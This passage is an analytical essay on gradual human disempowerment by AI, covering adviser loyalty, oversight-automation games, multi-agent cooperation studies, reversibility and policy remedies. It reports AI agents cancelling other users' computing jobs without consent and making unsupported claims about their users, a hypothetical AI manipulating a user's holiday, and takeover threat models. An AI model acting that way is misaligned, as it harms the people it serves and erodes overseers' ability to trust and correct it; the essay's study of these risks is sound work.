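An adviser can't simply do what its user wants if the user wants incompatible things. Kulveit calls this self-unalignment. Suppose you ask an AI to help you get more done at work. It could succeed by making you care less about your friends, family and hobbies, but that would damage most of what you value.

An AI that acted on what it thought a person really wanted, rather than on what they asked for, could also go wrong. In another of Kulveit's examples, someone asks for a good place to take their partner on holiday. The AI simulates years of the person's reflection, decides that they secretly want to leave the partner, and books somewhere horrible to start a fight. Few people would call that loyal, even if the AI were right about the relationship.

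Groups have the same difficulty, even when each member's wishes are perfectly clear. Imagine that a town's voters fall into three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Library | Bypass | Tax cut |
| B | Bypass | Tax cut | Library |
| C | Tax cut | Library | Bypass |

Suppose two-thirds of a town's voters prefer a library to a bypass, two-thirds prefer the bypass to a tax cut, and two-thirds prefer the tax cut to the library. Whichever option an AI recommends for the town, a majority would prefer one of the others. If the town votes on the options two at a time, the order of the votes determines the winner, so an AI that set the agenda could choose the winner without misrepresenting anyone's preferences.

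One reply is that users could tell their AI not to guess at hidden wishes, and developers could make it favour the wishes people endorse on reflection. This would probably prevent the worst holidays. But Byrnes notes that the wisdom would then come from the developers, who would decide which of the user's wishes counted. An AI that made people wiser would also be steering them, so they would be less in control. Kulveit admits that existing models sometimes handle conflicting values surprisingly sensibly, and that people may get lucky.

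### Two firms with honest advisers

Even if everyone knew what they wanted and got excellent advice, people could still lose control because of what others do.

Two firms must each decide whether to keep human oversight of their AI or automate that oversight. Automation is cheaper and wins customers from a rival that keeps human oversight. The table shows what each firm's owners gain in a year, including the value they place on staying in control, with the first firm's result listed first.

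| | Second firm keeps human oversight | Second firm automates it |
|---|---|---|
| First firm keeps human oversight | 10, 10 | 5, 13 |
| First firm automates it | 13, 5 | 7, 7 |

If the second firm keeps its overseers, the first gains 13 by automating and 10 by keeping its own. If the second firm automates, the first gains 7 by automating too and 5 by keeping its overseers. An honest adviser would tell the first firm to automate in either case, and the second firm's adviser would give the same advice. Each firm then gains 7 instead of the 10 it would have gained if both had kept their overseers, even though nobody was deceived and neither AI disobeyed.

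The result can change if the firms face the same choice every year. Each could promise to keep its overseers as long as the other does, and to automate for good if the other ever stops. Let *w* be the weight that owners give to next year's results compared with this year's. Keeping oversight forever is worth 10 / (1 − *w*). Automating now is worth 13 this year and 7 in every later year, for a total of 13 + 7*w* / (1 − *w*). Keeping oversight is worth at least as much if *w* is 0.5 or more.

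So fairly patient owners could cooperate without a contract. They would need more patience if cheating were hard to detect. If a firm could automate secretly and earn higher profits for two years before its rival noticed, *w* would have to be at least 0.71. If one year's advantage were enough to drive the rival out of business, the rival's threat would not deter the firm.

An enforceable agreement would work even if the firms were impatient. If a firm that automates must pay a penalty of 4, automating brings it 9 instead of 13 when the other firm keeps its overseers, and 3 instead of 7 when the other automates, so keeping oversight is better in both cases. Honest advisers would urge both firms to sign, and could draft the terms and check that both sides obeyed them. Kosoy suggests that AI systems might also redesign themselves to cooperate better, since each would have reason to do so if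 there were even a small chance that others would.

But a third firm might refuse to sign, and competition law often forbids rivals to agree on how they will compete. A government could require oversight by law, but it would then face the same choice in relation to other countries. One of Kulveit's co-authors thinks the main question is how hard such agreements would be to reach. Loyal advisers may be enough if reaching them is easy, but otherwise people could walk into the trap "with eyes wide open".

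### One agent for everyone or one each

Researchers have begun to test how well AI agents cooperate when each serves a different person. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave groups of simulated users a shared resource that couldn't satisfy everyone. In some trials a single AI, the coordinator, served the whole group. In others each user had a separate agent, and the agents could usually message one another. The study covered five models and 77 scenarios in four settings.

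In one setting, researchers shared a limited overnight computing budget. In another, programmers needed their corrections merged before a software release. In a third, urgent patients sought appointments at a fully booked clinic, which had to rebook the patients they displaced. The table shows results for two of Anthropic's models when separate agents could communicate. The first two rows show the share of the best possible value the group achieved, and the last shows how often the clinic both saw the urgent patient in time and rebooked the displaced patient.

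| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, agents arranged shared meals or trips, and one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator followed that request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

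Many of the failures were mundane. As groups sharing the computing budget grew from four to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the meal and travel tasks, someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often acted before the message arrived. The GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut other users' computing jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per trial, while Opus 5 never did. Trials with such interference usually had better overall results, so an agent's respect for other users sometimes led to a worse result overall.

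Simple remedies helped a great deal. At the clinic, firmer instructions raised the separate agents' success rates to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, well above their coordinators' rates. A team leader with clear priorities also helped agents share the computing budget. These results suggest that separate agents can cooperate if someone designs the rules. Paliskara and colleagues warn, however, that there may be nobody to do this when such groups form by themselves.

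The experiments involved scheduling and budgets, and nobody told the agents that human control was at stake, so the results provide little evidence about how superintelligent advisers would negotiate. They do give reason to doubt that good individual agents will automatically cooperate well. The gap between separate agents and a single coordinator was also not always smaller with the more capable Claude model. When clinic patients gave all their information in one call, separate agents trailed the coordinator by 12 percentage points with Opus 5 and by 3.5 with Sonnet 5. Giving everyone the same coordinator would avoid much of this problem, but whoever controlled it would have enormous power, and it could no longer be loyal to each person alone.

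Advisers may also do harm by thinking alike. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), a warning given to every agent led the main model tested to keep avoiding a road that would have been quicker. Of 240 human participants, 129 had average journeys of under an hour, but none of the agents did. Mixed groups of people and agents did better than groups of agents alone. But when agents were the majority in a mixed group, they had higher costs than the people, so anyone who delegated the choice to an agent could have been worse off.

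Variety among AI agents can help. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents choosing between services with limited capacity. With two of the models, groups wasted less capacity when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one, even though the agents chose each service about as often overall in both cases. Like the voters who all followed the same AI, people with separate advisers could all make the same mistake if the advisers ran on the same model.

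### Checking the adviser

The argument depends on advisers telling the truth, which current models don't do reliably. In the meal and travel tasks, Paliskara and colleagues found that agents made at least one unsupported claim about a person in 58% of Opus 5 trials and 53% of Sonnet 5 trials. For example, a claim would count as unsupported if an agent told the others, without evidence, that its user was happy to pay more. The percentages are uncertain because Opus 5 judged which claims were unsupported, and the researchers didn't compare its judgments with human ones. Some of the claims may also have been careless rather than deceitful, but two people still can't bargain through their agents if neither agent can be trusted to describe what its user wants.

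Better models may make fewer such errors, but their advice may also be harder to check. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes a likely future in which very few people understand the most important fields. A shareholder could still notice that an adviser got the date of a meeting wrong, but not that it misjudged who would control the company in 20 years.

People could compare answers from several companies' advisers and look for disagreement, which would help most if the advisers had different training and owners. They could also ask questions whose honest answers would hurt the company that made the adviser, such as whether a rival's product was better or whether the user should rely on AI less. An adviser that failed these tests would be a poor choice to warn people that they were losing power to its maker. Passing them would justify more trust, but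 only on questions where someone could still recognise the right answer.

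## Whether the process can be stopped or reversed

A trustworthy warning is useful only if people can still act on it. Writers on gradual disempowerment often conflate three claims: that handing over control will be hard to resist, that the loss will be hard to notice, and that it will be impossible to reverse.

A process can be hard to notice, hard to resist or hard to reverse without being the other two. Traffic jams are easy to notice, and cities can reduce them, but they are hard to resist because each driver gains by driving. Leaded petrol harmed people for decades before most of them knew, and then governments banned it. American hunters could see passenger pigeon flocks shrinking and could have stopped shooting, but nobody can bring the species back.

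Handing over control is hard to resist if anyone who holds back loses badly to rivals, and if the rivals can't agree on a common limit. This could happen even if everyone sees it happening. The loss of control is hard to notice if the signs people watch, such as incomes, elections and public services, stay good while people's influence falls. The loss is permanent only if people have no realistic way to reverse it. The claim that it is permanent is the strongest of the three and needs the most support.

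In *Disempowerment spirals*, Raymond Douglas and Owen Cotton-Barratt describe how disempowerment could become harder to reverse as it grows. Their example is a city that falls under the control of a criminal gang. The gang intimidates witnesses, corrupts the police and gains a reputation that keeps its opponents quiet, so each success weakens the people who might have stopped the next one.

Such spirals can end. The Mafia had this kind of hold on Palermo, yet an Italian court convicted more than 300 of its members in 1987. But the prosecutors had the support of a national state that the Mafia didn't control. If people everywhere lost their influence, there would be nobody outside to help them.

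A commenter on *Disempowerment spirals* expects people to react much earlier, because the public already distrusts AI and will respond once its power is clearly visible. This is a good reply to the claim that nobody will notice, but a weaker one to the claim that people can't resist, since company managers who distrust AI may still need it to keep up with competitors.

### What could make a loss permanent

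Lost skills alone probably wouldn't make the process irreversible. The US Naval Academy dropped its course in navigating by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. Some officers still knew how to do it, and ships could keep using satellites while the students learned. If a profession with 40-year careers stopped recruiting, about half its members would be gone after 20 years and the last would retire after 40. People would then have to learn from books, recordings or the AI itself, which would be slow but possible.

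Dependence on AI-run infrastructure is more serious, because people might not survive while they learned to run it themselves. They could recover if they could take back one part at a time. If engineers returned 5% of an electricity grid to human control each year, they would finish in 20 years. But if every part worked only when AI coordinated it with all the others, there would be no part they could safely take back first. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) predicts that as AI systems take more actions and become more tightly linked, this danger will rise faster than people would expect from error rates.

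Automated police and soldiers could stop people who had both the skills and the will to take back control. Legal rights for AI could have a similar effect, because if AI systems owned companies and voted, people who wanted control back would have to confiscate property or win elections against voters who could copy themselves. If the systems were conscious, confiscation might also be morally wrong. Lost skills and dependence would mostly make recovery slow and expensive, but force and legal power could let a person or a machine block it.

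*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates how long recovery might remain possible. In this model, governments keep moving money and experts from long-term problems to visible crises. They also give AI more decisions because it is faster, and officials gradually lose the ability to challenge it. Without remedies, governments pass a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Ordinary remedies, such as procedures for contesting AI decisions, delay that point to between 25 and 35 years.

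The model assumes that a point of no return exists, so it can't show that real governments have one. Sahoo treats the delay as a failure because the outcome is the same. But an extra 10 or 15 years would be valuable if people used the time to find something better.

### Measuring influence

People could act sooner if they could measure what they were losing. The website *Tracking AI Influence* collects indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and other parts of society. But *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that figures on AI use often don't distinguish uses that strengthen people from uses that weaken them. For example, programmers who write all their code with AI may still be building exactly what they want. The post suggests asking whether people can predict what a system will do. An artist who can produce the picture she has in mind has more power over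 her work than one who picks the best of what the machine offers.

The labour share is easier to obtain, but it doesn't reliably track people's influence. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026) reports that labour productivity in high-income countries rose 29% between 1999 and 2024 while real wages rose 15%, and that the US labour share fell by 4.2 percentage points over roughly the same period. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so much of this probably had other causes. Like employment figures, the labour share would also fail to show the lost influence of professionals who were well paid to sign whatever an AI drafted.

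*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposes an index for one person who relies on an AI adviser. The index is what the person could have achieved alone minus what they can expect to achieve with the adviser, judged by the goals they had at the start. For someone who could have saved $100,000 alone but is on course to save $90,000 with the adviser, the index is $10,000. It doesn't cover an adviser that changes what the person wants.

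Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at RAND, began to wonder how people would know that they were losing their agency, according to RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose counting the groups that are able to settle a decision. They look at how many such groups there are, how small the smallest ones are and whether people or machines belong to them. Here is how this would work for a committee that decides by majority vote:

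| Committee | Smallest groups that can win a vote | Groups of people only | Groups of AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Three people, two AI systems | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Two people, three AI systems | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Three people | 3 | 3 | 0 |

People lose influence when AI systems join the committee or when the committee shrinks. Moon and Boudreaux add a less visible route, in which AI chooses which options reach the committee. Five people might still hold every vote but be unable to pass anything the AI had left out. Their model ends with a single group that can settle every question.

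This method would count an official as influential even if she approved everything. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests planting errors in the AI's advice, which would reveal this. If staff at a benefits office accept 99% of an AI's recommendations but catch 45 of 50 planted errors, the high approval rate is probably harmless. If they catch only 5, the AI is making the decisions. A commenter on the post warns that such tests will mostly contain errors that people expect, and will miss staff who see a problem but keep quiet for fear of liability. The office should also record whether reporting an error changes the result.

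### Reserving decisions and property for people

Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human decisions in important areas and restricting AI systems' ownership of assets. Moon and Boudreaux propose minimum levels of human participation in democratic government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure. Sahoo's *Policy Myopia* proposes constitutionally protecting budgets for preventing long-term problems, and requiring people to deliberate over the most consequential decisions even when AI could decide faster.

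The main objection is that a required human decision can become a formality. An official who must approve 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* suggests watching for chains of approval in which people ratify a result without examining the reasons for it. A rule that reserved a few important decisions for people, and gave them enough time to decide, would protect more human influence than one that required a person to sign every form.

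A ban on AI ownership is easier to draft. Idaho and Utah already have laws against granting legal personhood to AI, which make it harder for a machine to own anything there in its own name. But a company with human shareholders can own the assets and let an AI run everything. The ban would stop AI from acquiring rights that people couldn't easily take back, but it would do little to keep people in charge of what they owned.

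### Taxes and shares

Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. At a rate of 10%, an AI company would owe the government 10 cents on a customer's $1 bill. The tax would go to the country where the customer was, so a company couldn't avoid it by moving its data centres. Cloud providers would check the number of tokens against their own records. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount for each type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model. Irwin and colleagues accept that researchers don't yet know how to make the first two methods reliable.

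A company could avoid the tax by running a freely available model on its own computers, since nobody would bill it for tokens. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to find such companies. A bigger weakness is that they would exempt businesses' own use of AI in order to protect investment. They present the tax as a kind of robot tax, meant to remove machines' tax advantage over workers, but the exemption would leave most of that advantage in place.

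Members of the US House of Representatives introduced a similar bill, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), in August. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), major AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever was more. The rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%, and the money would fund new jobs in construction and care.

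The automatic increase is a good idea because displaced workers wouldn't have to fight for a higher tax when they had the least political power. But the starting rate would hardly affect a company's decision to automate. If $30,000 of AI can replace an employee who costs $80,000, a 2% tax on the AI adds $600 to the company's cost. In *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Leddy quotes two Brookings researchers who think an AI-specific tax "would likely do far less than its supporters hope" and prefer broader taxes on capital.

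Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give the public shares in them. The plan includes dividend payments and money for housing (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). It would spread ownership much more widely than the stock market does. But Kimball objects that it would give the government major control over the companies and a reason never to let them fail (*Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, 2026).

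Voters too would have a reason to oppose limits on AI if half its profits paid for their dividends, because any limit would cost them money. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be looking for insurance against regulation. Public ownership would help most if it came with rules that people wouldn't abandon for the sake of their dividends.

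### Delegates, institutions and culture

Kulveit and colleagues also want to strengthen human influence directly, through faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that represent people's interests. A delegate could read a proposed regulation, work out how it would affect its user and send a comment to the agency in time. However, *Sociopolitical Risks of AI* describes how one citizen could use AI to generate thousands of plausible comments, so that the agency must either make it harder to comment or stop taking comments seriously. The agency could accept only one comment from each verified person, but it would probably still need AI to read them all, and the official in charge would see only a summary.

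Their most ambitious suggestion is to learn how to align whole institutions, and the economy, culture and state together, with what people want. This would address burdens that one system shifts onto another, but it is closer to a research programme than a policy. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* adds that the framework depends on institutions already serving people well enough to correct mistakes, and that proposals built on the framework may fail if we have measured this wrongly. For example, a health insurer that already ignored its customers would need reform before anyone tried to preserve how it works now.

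Sahoo's *Memetic Capture* proposes overseeing AI's influence on culture through assemblies of randomly chosen citizens, with guaranteed places for cultural minorities. Regulators would have to follow the assemblies' decisions, and companies would need permission before releasing a new class of cultural AI, such as a new type of companion. Requiring permission in advance makes sense if people can't recognise afterwards that their own tastes have changed. But a body that can block new forms of culture could easily become a censor, and a government that had lost touch with its citizens would be tempted to control it.

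### Why one country may hesitate

Any limit that reduces output rewards whoever evades it. Kulveit and colleagues accept that restrictions on AI would be stopgaps and would need international coordination to last. Chin and colleagues point out that no single authority sets humanity's goals.

How much rivals would gain depends on whether a rule slows a country's growth or only lowers its output. If a rule slows growth from 5% to 3% a year, a rival that started equal and kept growing at 5% will have an economy 47% larger after 20 years. If the rule lowers output by 2% without slowing growth, the country stays 2% behind. Jury trials are slow and expensive, but countries have kept them for centuries without being ruined by competitors. Some protections for human influence may be affordable in the same way, even without a treaty. Others, such as keeping people in control of AI research, might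 slow growth.

Past agreements to limit technologies show what helps such limits last. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has held. Its members restricted trade in them with countries that stayed out, rich members helped poorer ones pay to comply, and companies found substitutes. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after joining. In 1922 five naval powers agreed to limit their battleships, which were few and hard to hide. They competed to build cruisers instead, and the limits ended in 1936 after Japan withdrew.

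Irwin and colleagues note that the United States and China contain most of the AI supply chain, and that a small number of companies build the leading models. An agreement on developing the most advanced AI therefore looks possible, since few parties would have to negotiate and large data centres are hard to hide. Such an agreement would fall well short of Bostrom's singleton. But with so few parties, either country could block it by refusing to join. When European countries taxed digital services, many of them provided by American companies, the United States threatened them with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a coalition could resist such pressure better than one country, as the European Union did with its privacy law.

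An agreement to keep people in charge of ordinary decisions would be much harder to verify than one on chips, which inspectors can count. They can't easily tell whether the officials in another country's finance ministry still understand the budgets they sign. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* warns that even in armed forces, the decline in human control might be too subtle to detect before people had ceded their authority. States could agree to plant errors in each other's military systems to test whether people catch them, but few generals would welcome foreign testers.

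### What current law covers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the strongest general requirement for human oversight. Companies that supply AI for high-risk uses, including hiring, credit, policing and the courts, must design it so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The Act also mentions people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these rules, for many uses until as late as December 2027. The EU's older data protection law also gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made entirely by machines.

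These rules protect the person whose loan or job application is under review, but they don't limit how many decisions a society may hand over to AI in total. The AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to reduce "systemic" risks, which it defines broadly enough to include harm to society. Regulators might one day apply this to a gradual loss of human influence. But the duty falls on the developer of each model, while the loss would come from choices made by thousands of its customers.

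California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Over 20 years, a country could lose its influence without an event that a company would have to report under either law.

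None of these laws addresses cumulative loss of influence, but legislators could start to address it without a treaty. They could require hospitals, banks and ministries to plant errors in their AI's advice, publish how many their staff caught, and practise running essential services without the AI for a few days each year. The burden would be small and wouldn't grow over time, so a country that did this alone would lose little to its rivals.
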